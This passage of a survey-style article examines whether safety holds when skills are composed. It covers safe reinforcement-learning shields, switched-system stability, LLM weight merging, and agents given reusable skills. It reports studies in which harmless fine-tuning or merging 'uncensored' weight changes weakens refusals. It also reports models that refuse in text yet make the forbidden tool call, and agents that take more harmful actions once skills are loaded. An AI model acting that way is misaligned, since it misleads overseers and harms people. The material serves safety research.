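Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall make a stronger claim in their 2026 workshop paper, *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*. They write in the abstract that their method's logical composition "ensures that safety rules are never violated".

The Safe-Comp system learns two versions of each skill. The direct version takes the shortest route to a region and ignores everything else. The safe version receives a penalty for entering other labelled regions on the way. To build a combined skill, Safe-Comp follows the direct version through the environment and substitutes the safe version's action whenever the next step would break a rule. This check works like a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

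The claim holds only if the agent trains in a simulator, the environment stays the same afterwards, actions have predictable results, and every hazard is a labelled region. Most importantly, the safe version must itself be safe, with no dead ends or loops. Chen and colleagues state this condition in the body of the paper, but it means the original training has to solve most of the problem, because switching to the safe version doesn't help in a state from which that version enters a hazard.

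The method also fails to learn avoidance when the region to avoid touches or overlaps the region to reach. In training, the safe version treats connected regions as one region, so it never learns to avoid one part on the way to another. Chen and colleagues advise designers to keep such regions apart, which is possible on a drawn map but difficult in a kitchen, where a spill may be right beside the table.

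Its version of "and" is weaker too, because it adds the two skills' values, whereas Nangue Tasse and colleagues take the smaller of the two. It can therefore favour an action that does very well on one condition and badly on the other, as the option keyboard's weighted sums can.

Each experiment is a single trajectory in a small simulated world. In a grid of nine rooms, the robot had to reach one corner while avoiding another. The shortest correct route took 25 steps, the safe version took 30 and the combined version took 28. The results, which Chen and colleagues call preliminary, support the idea that switching between the two versions can shorten a cautious route, but they are too few to test a claim that something never happens.

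## What happens when safe skills run one after another?

Safe-Comp's cautious skill protects the robot only if it can handle the state the robot is in when the skill takes over. The same is true of every skill in a sequence.

Let $S_i$ be the set of states from which skill i is safe, and $E_i$ the set of states in which it can end after starting in $S_i$. A chain that begins in $S_1$ is safe if each skill ends where the next may safely begin:

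$$E_i \subseteq S_{i+1}$$

Suppose a skill for crossing a room can end at any speed up to 1.2 m/s, and a skill for carrying a cup is safe at starting speeds up to 0.8 m/s. If the robot usually arrives at 0.7 m/s, most trials will go well, but the chain fails the condition because the robot can arrive faster than 0.8 m/s. Adding a braking skill between them fixes this if it is safe at starting speeds up to 1.5 m/s and ends below 0.5 m/s.

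The condition makes a skill library much easier to check. Ten skills can run in over 3.6 million orders even if each runs exactly once, but there are only 90 ordered pairs to inspect. But the state description must include everything that matters to the next skill. If the limit is one bump in total, as in the two-room example, the state has to record how many bumps have already happened. *Skill Machines* avoids this issue in its temporal-logic plans by assuming that the agent can achieve every event from every state.

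### A robot that juggles across an obstacle

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, turned the handover condition into a method for building robot controllers. One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the other's domain, the set of states from which the other reaches its own goal. For safety, they restricted each domain to a set of obstacle-free states that the controller never leaves.

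The method works backwards from the final goal:

1. Start with a controller that reaches the goal.
2. Add the controllers that prepare it, then the controllers that prepare those, and so on.
3. While the robot is running, use the controller nearest the goal in this ordering whose domain contains the current state.

If each controller's domain is safe, the combination is safe too. If something knocks the robot into a different state, it uses whichever controller covers that state instead of following a fixed plan.

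Burridge and colleagues tested running skills in sequence on a robot arm with a flat paddle. The arm had to bat a ping-pong ball along its workspace, knock it over a thin beam and bring it to rest on the paddle. It used 11 controllers, mostly for juggling at different positions. The arm couldn't switch directly from juggling to holding the ball still because the ball was bouncing too high, so a catching controller first took energy out of the bounce.

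With gentle throws, the robot succeeded in 49 of 60 trials. It lost the ball five times over the beam and six times in the handover from catching to holding. For the next 60 trials, the researchers restricted catching to a smaller range of starting states and added backup controllers to recover stray balls. The robot succeeded 57 times, though the researchers couldn't show that the backups' domains were safe. Failed catches rose from 12 to 55, and the robot recovered from 52 of them. In successful trials, the average time from launching the ball over the beam to holding it rose from 3.9 to 5.8 seconds. The trials don't separate the effect of the stricter handover from that of the backups.

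With wild throws, the robot succeeded in only 23 of 60 trials, although it handled 23 of the 25 balls that were thrown well and landed near the paddle. The domains described the ball but not the arm, which often couldn't reach the ball in time. In the first set of trials, errors in estimating the ball's position also triggered 98 switches back to an earlier controller, though the robot reversed them before hitting the ball. A handover condition that holds in theory can therefore fail in practice because the description of the state is incomplete or the robot misjudges which state it is in.

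### Stable controllers that diverge together

The handover condition assumes that each skill runs until it reaches its end region. If skills are interrupted early, even two controllers that each work from every starting state can fail when combined. Control theorists study this problem in switched systems, which move between several modes of behaviour. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a car with a manual gearbox. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) sets out three questions about such systems: when they are stable under any switching, when they are stable under restricted switching, and how to design switching that makes them stable.

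A well-known example from Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*, has two controllers. The state (x, y) consists of two errors that should both be zero, and each controller changes it at a rate given by a matrix:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\-100&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&100\\-10&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues of −1 ± 31.6i. The −1 means the errors shrink over time, and the 31.6 means the state circles the target quickly, in this case clockwise. Each controller is stable when used alone, since it brings the errors to zero from any starting point.

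Its path is a stretched spiral, however. Apart from the gradual shrinking, $A_2$ keeps $x^2 + 10y^2$ constant. If the state starts at (0, 1), this quantity is 10, so the state reaches the horizontal axis at x = √10, or about 3.16. The quarter turn takes 0.05 seconds, and shrinking over that time reduces the distance to about 3.0, a factor of 0.95. In the next quadrant, $A_2$ would bring the state back toward the origin, but switching to $A_1$ stretches it further. Using $A_2$ in quadrants one and three and $A_1$ in quadrants two and four therefore multiplies the distance by about 3 every quarter turn.

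| Distance from the target after | 1 quarter turn | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_2$ alone | 3.0 | 0.91 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| Switching as above | 3.0 | 9.1 | 27 | 82 |
| Switching the other way round | 0.30 | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.0082 |

The last row swaps where the two controllers are used, and the errors vanish much faster than with either controller alone. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, even give an example of a stable system built from two controllers that are not stable on their own. Knowing how each controller behaves alone is therefore not enough to predict how a sequence of them will behave.

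Stability is also a weaker property than safety. $A_2$ is stable on its own, but it takes the state from a distance of 1 to a distance of 3 before bringing it back. If there is a hazard at distance 2, the controller isn't safe from that starting point.

### What restores stability

One remedy is to wait long enough between switches. In this example, running either controller for t seconds multiplies the distance by at most √10 · e⁻ᵗ, where √10 accounts for the stretching and e⁻ᵗ for the shrinking. This factor is below 1 when t exceeds about 1.15 seconds, which is nearly six full turns. If every run lasts longer than that, each one brings the state closer to the target.

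Lin and Antsaklis explain that occasional quicker switches do no lasting harm if the average time between switches is long enough. They can still do temporary harm, as in the example, where three badly timed quarter turns multiply the distance by 27 before any later wait reduces it. A compulsory wait is also a problem for a cautious robot, which may need to switch to its emergency stop immediately.

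The other remedy is a common Lyapunov function, an energy function shared by all the controllers. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that falls whichever controller is running. Since no controller can raise the number, switching between them can't raise it either, whatever the order or timing. If every state with an energy of at most 1 is free of hazards, handovers within that region are also safe, because every controller can start there safely and none can take the system out of it.

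Branicky's pair has no such function, because the switched system diverges. Squared distance, for example, changes at these rates:

$$A_1:\; -2(x^2+y^2) - 180xy \qquad\qquad A_2:\; -2(x^2+y^2) + 180xy$$

At (1, 1), $A_1$ lowers the squared distance from the origin at a rate of 184, and $A_2$ raises it at a rate of 176. The harmful switching rule uses each controller in the quadrants where that controller increases the distance nearly everywhere.

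Common energy functions can be hard to find. Lin and Antsaklis report that a linear system that is stable under arbitrary switching always has one, though not necessarily in the simple quadratic form that engineers usually look for first. Failing to find a quadratic one therefore doesn't show that the combination is dangerous.

*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) proved a less demanding condition that gives each controller its own energy function. The system stays near the target if, whenever a controller switches on, its energy is lower than when it last switched off. The harmful rule fails this test because the energy of $A_2$, $x^2 + 10y^2$, is about 9 when $A_2$ switches off after the first quarter turn and about 820 when it next switches on. A designer could block a switch that fails the test if staying with the current controller is safe.

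Testing a skill library on repeating patterns of switches can miss a failure. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) proves that a system can converge under every such pattern and still not be stable under arbitrary switching. Smoothing the handover between skills so that the motion doesn't change abruptly doesn't guarantee stability either. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* constructs an unstable system from stable parts with no abrupt change at the switches.

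### How small risks add up

Most learned skills have some chance of failing even when the handovers are good. If step i is safe with probability $p_i$ and the steps are independent, the whole chain is safe with probability

$$P = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

Twenty steps that are each 99% safe are only 82% safe together, since 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. For the whole chain to be 99% safe, each step would have to be about 99.95% safe, which means one failure in 2,000 runs instead of one in 100. A test of 100 runs per skill is far too small to tell these two failure rates apart.

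Even if the failures aren't independent, the chain is between 80% and 99% safe, as long as each step really has a 1% risk within the chain. It would be 99% safe if all the failures came from a single cause, such as a faulty sensor on 1% of trips, and 80% safe if no two failures happened on the same trip.

Bad handovers can break that last assumption. Suppose 5% of handovers leave the robot moving too fast, which raises its risk of failure on the next step from 1% to 50%. The average risk per step is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%. Over twenty steps, the chance of avoiding any failure falls to about 50%, even though each skill succeeded 99% of the time in its own test. Chains of agent skills can fail in the same way when one skill passes a bad file or a mistaken assumption to the next.

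### Skills learned only from successes

Options include a rule for where they may start, which a designer could use to enforce safe handovers. Two early studies instead made the options' learning sensitive to risk. Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016), in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, trained risk-aware skills for simulated football, and the players learned to waste time when that suited the state of the game. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, discouraged options from visiting states where the outcome was hard to predict, which reduced the variance of the return. Even with lower variance, an option may still end where the next one can't safely start.

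Later systems learn skills from recorded behaviour. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) found in *SAFER* that using only safe, successful recordings can encourage unsafe actions. The skill model learns which actions are likely in each situation, and a new policy then tends to choose from the likely ones. If the recordings contain no unsafe actions, the model never learns that they are unlikely. Models of this kind often handle unfamiliar data badly and can rate it as more likely than their training data. Slack and colleagues found that PARROT, an earlier method that learns only from successes, gave high likelihoods to unsafe actions.

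SAFER trains on both kinds of recording. For a safe action $a$ and an unsafe action $a_{\text{unsafe}}$ in state $s$, the main part of its training objective is to maximise

$$\log p(a \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)$$

This makes safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The variable c summarises the safety context, which the system infers from recent camera images. It might record where an obstacle was before the arm blocked the view. When learning a new task, the policy can choose only from a range of actions near the centre of the model's distribution, where safe actions should be concentrated. Slack and colleagues set this range so that at most 15% of the actions in it were unsafe according to the recordings.

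The SAFER study built 40 simulated tasks based on the game Operation, in which a robot arm must lift an object out of a box without touching the box. It trained policies on six of the harder ones for 50,000 steps each, with no safety signal in the reward. The table compares SAFER with PARROT and with an agent that learned from scratch.

| Task | PARROT: success | SAFER: success | From scratch: violations | PARROT: violations | SAFER: violations |
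|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 21% | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 |
| 2 | 13% | 87% | 876 | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 1,055 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 16% | 28% | 2,736 | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 34% | 54% | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 6% | 83% | 756 | 932 | 7 |

PARROT caused more violations than learning from scratch on three tasks and fewer on the other three, so skills learned from successes don't always make an agent less safe. SAFER had the fewest violations on every task, although its lead over PARROT on tasks 3 and 4 was small compared with the variation between runs. The context variable matters, since without it SAFER's success rate on tasks 2 and 5 never exceeded 10%. But it doesn't account for all of SAFER's advantage, because a version of PARROT with a similar variable did poorly.

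The 15% setting would be a weak guarantee for a long chain. Twenty independent actions with a 15% risk each would all be safe only 4% of the time. In practice, just under 1% of SAFER's steps were violations. The method also needs labelled examples of failure, which may not exist for the most serious dangers.

### Predicting a skill's risk before using it

Safe Skill Planning, the method in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), checks each skill in the state where the agent is about to use it. A skill is a short sequence of actions that a neural network has compressed into a list of numbers. A second network predicts the probability that using the skill in that state will lead to a violation before the sequence ends.

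Recordings contain few violations, and an action that caused no violation may still have come close to one. Zhang and Guo therefore don't treat uneventful examples as safe. They label a state-skill pair unsafe if a violation occurred while the skill ran, and leave the other pairs unlabelled. The training method assumes that an estimated share of the unlabelled pairs are also unsafe.

Before each skill, the agent carries out a search:

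1. It samples candidate skills from its current policy.
2. It keeps the few with the lowest predicted risk.
3. It samples new candidates similar to those and repeats the selection several times.
4. It picks a skill from the final group and carries it out.

The search itself does not use reward, so reward affects the choice only through the policy that supplies the first candidates. The risk predictor continues to learn from what happens after each choice.

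Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or hitting the ground with the head. They divided the average reward per step by the number of violations over a million training steps. The method scored highest on three robots, but its lead on the humanoid was negligible. It scored 0.72 there, against 0.71 for Recovery RL, an earlier method that switches to a learned recovery skill when danger is near. On the fourth robot, which had four legs, the method scored 23.5 and another earlier method scored 28.7. An agent that has more accidents can still score higher if it earns much more reward, so the ratio isn't a direct measure of caution.

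Other tests give better evidence that the predictor helps. On the two robots where the researchers tried removing it, the balance between reward and violations clearly worsened. Replacing the repeated search with a single round also made results worse on these robots. Using only a tenth of the recorded experience lowered the ratio from 23.5 to 10.1 on the four-legged robot and from 8.9 to 4.9 on the one-legged hopper.

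The predictor estimates risk only up to the end of the current skill, so it doesn't fully account for how that skill affects the risk of the next one. Suppose one skill has a 1% risk but leaves the robot off balance, so that every possible next skill has a 20% risk. Another has a 3% risk but leaves the robot steady, with a 1% risk on the next skill. A search for the lowest immediate risk favours the first, even though the total risk across that skill and the next is about 21%, compared with about 4% for the second.

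## Does caution survive when skills are merged in a model's weights?

An agent can check skills one at a time when they run in sequence, but not when they are merged into a single network. People merge language models because they can add a maths skill to a cautious chat model by simple arithmetic on the weights, without further training. Much of a chat model's caution consists of refusing harmful requests. Whether the model still refuses them after merging depends on the starting model and on the direction and size of the change that each skill makes to the weights.

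### Skills as changes to the weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the model's weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_i$ is its weights after fine-tuning on skill i, the skill is the difference $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this difference much smaller to store. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W with a scaling factor γ:

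$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \gamma A B$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains only the 65,536 numbers in the matrices A and B if A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows. The pair is called an adapter. People can share it separately from the model, and can add it to the model or remove it.

Merging adds a weighted sum of such changes to the base:

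$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Setting every λ to 1 adds the changes in full, and setting each to 1/n averages the n changes. Some methods edit the changes first. TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts in sign, while DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest.

An invented model has two weights. The first controls maths and the second controls refusals, and the model refuses harmful requests if the second is at least 2.5. The base model's weights are (1, 1). Safety training adds (0, 2) and maths training adds (3, −1.5).

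| Merge | Weights | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Base + safety | (1, 3) | yes |
| Base + safety + maths | (4, 1.5) | no |
| Base + safety + ⅓ of maths | (2, 2.5) | yes |
| Base + average of safety and maths | (2.5, 1.25) | no |

The maths change cancels most of the safety change, and keeping the refusals means giving up two thirds of the improvement in maths. Averaging can also lose refusals by diluting the safety change. A maths change of (3, 0) wouldn't oppose the safety change, but averaging would still halve the safety change and leave the second weight at 2. In real networks, many weights contribute to refusals and their effects depend on one another, so designers have to test the merged model.

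### Harmless training can weaken refusals before any merging

The weight changes from maths training can weaken refusals even if the training examples contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on 100 harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests that it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they trained an adapter instead, the share was only 2.4% after 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6% with full fine-tuning on 100 examples, but reached only 9.1% with an adapter trained on 5,000.

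The full fine-tuning did fairly broad damage to Llama. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after those 100 examples, so gentler training might have preserved more refusals. The adapter results are harder to attribute to broad damage, because the MMLU score was still 65% after 5,000 examples.

The training seems to have overridden the refusals without erasing them. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activity from the cautious model into the fine-tuned one at the start of its reply. This restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing over complying. After the 100-example training, fine-tuning on ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%.

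Other studies found similar losses. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), adapter training on grade-school maths substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than training on harmful examples did. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on harmless agent tasks made several models less likely to refuse harmful ones. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless tool use raised its rate of leaking information in a misalignment test from 4.6% to 15.5%. The damage was narrow, since the model showed no scheming in separate tests.

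A source skill may therefore have lost some caution before anyone merges it.

### What merging does to refusals

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merged models from three cautious or partly cautious chat models. To each they added either a harmless maths adapter or the change from a publicly available "uncensored" model, whose makers had removed its refusals. They varied the merging method and the weight λ, then posed 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. These are the percentages of harmful answers when they simply added the weighted change:

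| Starting model | Skill added | Before merging | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | maths | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 65.2 |

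Adding one less cautious component makes the merged model refuse less, and the effect grows with that component's weight. The maths adapter's effect depended on the starting model. It made Mistral, which already answered almost half of the requests, considerably worse. The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama comes mostly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so it is safer to read those rows as showing no loss.

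The choice of merging method made little difference. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DARE's random dropping can reduce the spread of misaligned behaviour, but here a variant of DARE gave almost the same rates as plain addition. Ma and colleagues also found that merged models with similar results on plain requests could differ widely when someone tried to get around their refusals.

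Each of those merges added one skill. When several skills are merged, even sound adapters can interfere with one another. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked four adapters for defects, then merged them one after another into Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on grade-school maths and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a programming test. Adding the adapters' changes at half weight kept maths accuracy close to its original level. These tests measured task skill, but nothing in the arithmetic of merging would protect refusals from the same interference.

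Refusals can also survive merging better than other skills do. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse harmful prompts and another to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They merged the two by four methods, and each time the merged model kept the refusals but lost most of the ability to classify. The two sets of weight changes hardly overlapped in direction, but the refusal changes were four to five times larger in each layer. A merged model like this may refuse often but be worse at telling which requests it should refuse.

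Averaging weights can weaken a model's caution even when no new skill is added. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged each of two instruction-trained models with its base version, the model before that training. As the base's share grew, safety scores on a toxicity test fell, then levelled off near the base's score. The paper argues that such a mixture is always at least as safe as the base alone. The results roughly fit this claim, but averaging doesn't guarantee it, because a network's behaviour need not change in proportion to its weights.

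### SafeMERGE

Merging can also repair a model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety. This treats every layer alike. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, changed only the layers that seemed to have drifted from safe behaviour:

1. Train one adapter on the task and another on harmful requests paired with safe replies. The safety adapter needs at most 2,500 examples and can serve many tasks.
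2. In each layer, subtract the weights of the base model from those of its safety-trained version. The difference V represents what safety training changed.
3. Project the task adapter's change, $\Delta W_f$, onto the directions in V, using $C = VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert$.
4. Compute the cosine similarity ρ between the change and its projection. It is near 1 if the change lies mostly within those directions and near 0 if it lies mostly outside them.
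5. If ρ is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, mix in the safety adapter's change $\Delta W_s$. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

The mixture is a weighted average:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\, \Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\, \Delta W_s$$

In the two-weight example, safety training changed only the second weight. Projecting the maths change (3, −1.5) gives (0, −1.5), and the cosine similarity is 0.45, so the method merges. With α = 0.7 and a safety change of (0, 2), the result is (2.1, −0.45). Adding this to the cautious model (1, 3) gives a model with weights (3.1, 2.55), which still refuses and keeps 70% of the improvement in maths.

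Djuhera and colleagues tested this on four models after adapter training on grade-school maths. The table gives the percentage of replies to harmful requests that an automated judge marked unsafe, and the percentage of maths problems the models solved.

| Model | Unsafe: original | Unsafe: after maths training | Unsafe: SafeMERGE | Maths: original | Maths: after training | Maths: SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
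| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

SafeMERGE removed most or all of the added harm with almost no loss of maths accuracy, and results on medical questions were similar. Merging every layer with the original chat model did worse, leaving 17.7% of Qwen-2.5's replies unsafe and lowering its maths accuracy to 65.7%. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the maths training came closer to SafeMERGE's results, with 12.5% of replies unsafe and 77.8% maths accuracy.

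These figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because the researchers picked the safety adapter and compared thresholds using the same sets of harmful requests. They also tested only plain requests, and each merge combined one task skill with one safety adapter. The caution comes largely from that new adapter, so the results are better evidence that designers can restore caution than that it carries over.

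The maths adapter made Llama-3.1 less safe in this study, but the one Ma and colleagues merged into the same model did not. The two studies used different adapters, requests and judges. Knowing that an adapter teaches maths is evidently not enough to predict its effect on refusals.

### Is there a separate safety direction?

SafeMERGE's test for drifting layers can miss changes that weaken refusals. Djuhera and colleagues say it catches changes that oppose the safety direction, but reversing a change also reverses its projection, so the cosine similarity between the two stays the same. In the two-weight example, (1, 2) strengthens refusals and (1, −2) weakens them, but both score 0.89 and pass.

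Ma and colleagues instead treated overlap with a safety direction as the warning sign. They estimated the direction by comparing each model with a version modified not to refuse. The uncensored change they merged lay 99% within this direction, compared with about 0.1% for the maths and code changes. Their version of SafeMERGE deleted the layers with high overlap, nearly the reverse of the original rule. It cut Qwen's harmful answers from 46% to 16.5%, but this result doesn't test the published method.

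Their signal also missed some dangerous changes. Another uncensored model, made by ordinary fine-tuning, overlapped by only 0.1% but answered 63% of harmful requests. Merging it into Qwen raised harmful answers from 20% to 47%, and removing the overlapping part barely helped.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that safety has its own directions in a model's weights. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on maths problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay in the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly and lowered accuracy less. Across five models, the supposed safety directions amplified both useful and harmful learning.

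SafeMERGE can still work if this is right, because it adds a trained safety adapter rather than relying on projection to remove harm. The choice of layers seems to matter. When Djuhera and colleagues picked layers by the size of the change instead of its direction, Llama-3.1's maths accuracy dropped to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its replies were unsafe.

### Adapters in robot and driving policies

Adapters can store motor skills too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Expansion and Composition in Parameter Space*, kept each skill as an adapter on a shared policy and trained a small network, the composer, to set the weights afresh in each state s:

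$$W(s) = W_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(s)\, \Delta W_i$$

A car can then give more weight to a safety adapter near an obstacle and more to a speed adapter on an empty road, which a fixed merge can't do.

The researchers tested constraints on nine simulated driving tasks and eight tasks with other simulated robots. The library held a policy that copied recorded behaviour, an adapter trained for reward and an adapter trained for safety. The policies were diffusion models, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so the researchers could compare mixing the weights with mixing the noise estimates or the finished actions. Average costs below 1 are within the safety limit.

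| What the composer mixed | Driving: reward | Driving: cost | Other robots: reward | Other robots: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.67 | 2.02 | 0.58 | 3.20 |
| Noise estimates | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 4.24 |
| Weights | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Mixing weights kept the average cost within the limit on all 17 tasks, though one came close at 0.95. Mixing weights earned less reward than mixing actions. FISOR, an earlier method that doesn't combine adapters, was safer on the other robots, with a cost of 0.10 and a reward of 0.39.

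This is the clearest case of a merged model staying within a safety limit, but the composer was trained on safe examples of the combined task. Liu and colleagues gave it a few near-expert demonstrations chosen for low cost as well as high reward, from which it learned when to rely on the safety adapter. They did not report costs for their other experiments, on walking, running and changes in physics. The only comparison with fixed weights was in those experiments, so it is unknown whether a fixed merge of these adapters would have stayed within the limit.

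## Do language-model agents stay cautious when given reusable skills?

An agent skill works through the prompt, so loading one can't remove a refusal the way merging can, but it can still change what the agent does. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that agents carried out harmful requests more often when they had useful, harmless skills or experience to draw on.

### How an agent finds and reads a skill

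Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, used a common method to select skills for each request. A small neural network turns each skill in the library and each new request into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The software then picks the three skills whose numbers are closest to the request's and pastes their text into the prompt. The model reads these skills together with the request and its safety instructions before it acts.

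One of these skills has steps for locating an object, slicing it, dealing with any failure and confirming that both actions worked. It contains no guidance on which objects to leave alone, so in the vocabulary of options, it lacks a rule for when it should start and has only one for when it can. The software matches skills to requests by topic, so a request to slice something dangerous can bring up the same skill as a request to slice bread.

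Agents have been writing their own skills for several years. Voyager (2023), which played Minecraft, saved working programs in a library and reused them. ExpeL wrote down lessons from past attempts, and Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracted recurring routines from web tasks. SkillWeaver (2025) developed reusable operations for websites, while ReasoningBank stored general strategies. In 2026, systems such as SkillRL and SkillOpt also revised their stored skills using feedback. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers mainly studied whether skills help agents complete tasks.

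### Do refusals learned in chat carry over to actions?

To refuse a request in a conversation, a model only has to say no in text, but an agent must also not make the tool call, which is the structured command that queries a database or sends a message.

A model can refuse a request in writing and still make the forbidden tool call in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in fields such as finance and law, and all six sometimes did this. It happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. Most of the requests were attempts to get past safeguards, so the results don't show how common this is in ordinary use.

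*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on chat and tool versions of the same harmful requests. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the chat versions. When given the tool versions of requests they refused in chat, they made an unsafe tool call in 10% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it rarely called tools, not because it chose its actions more carefully. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those runs were unsafe.

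Merely having tools available accounts for part of the change. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models in chat and with tools. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the models had tools. A system prompt encouraging tool use made little difference alone, but refusals fell in all eight models once the relevant tools were visible, even when the models were told to reply in prose. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 40% with tools visible and 10% when told to use them.

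When the models had tools, their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful than in chat before the model refused it. Rodríguez and colleagues scored chat replies and tool calls by different methods, which may explain some of the gap. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes where possible.

An agent may therefore be less cautious than its chat behaviour suggests before anyone gives it a skill.

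### The same requests with and without skills

Zhang and colleagues measured what harmless skills add. They tested Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano with the same requests, tools and safety instructions, changing only whether the prompt included skills. Three benchmarks supplied pairs of harmless and harmful requests:

- SafeAgentBench, with 150 pairs of simulated household tasks.
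- AgentHarm, with 101 pairs of tasks that use online services and other tools.
- LPS-Bench, with 65 pairs of longer computer tasks.

The skills came from successful runs on other, harmless tasks. Accuracy is the percentage of harmless tasks the agent completed. The unsafe action rate is the percentage of runs on harmful requests in which it took at least one action that broke the safety rules. The last two columns give the percentage of those runs in which it achieved the harmful goal. All figures are averages over the five models.

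| Benchmark | Accuracy: no skills | Accuracy: skills | Unsafe actions: no skills | Unsafe actions: skills | Harmful goal: no skills | Harmful goal: skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 64.1 | 71.5 | 55.2 | 70.9 | 32.6 | 44.7 |
| AgentHarm | 64.6 | 75.4 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| LPS-Bench | 32.3 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 58.5 | 33.0 | 37.0 |

Across the benchmarks, accuracy and the unsafe action rate each rose by 10.3 points on average. The equal averages are a coincidence, since the household tasks had the smallest gain in accuracy and the largest rise in the unsafe action rate. Unsafe actions increased in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Skills written by experts were no safer, raising accuracy by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7.

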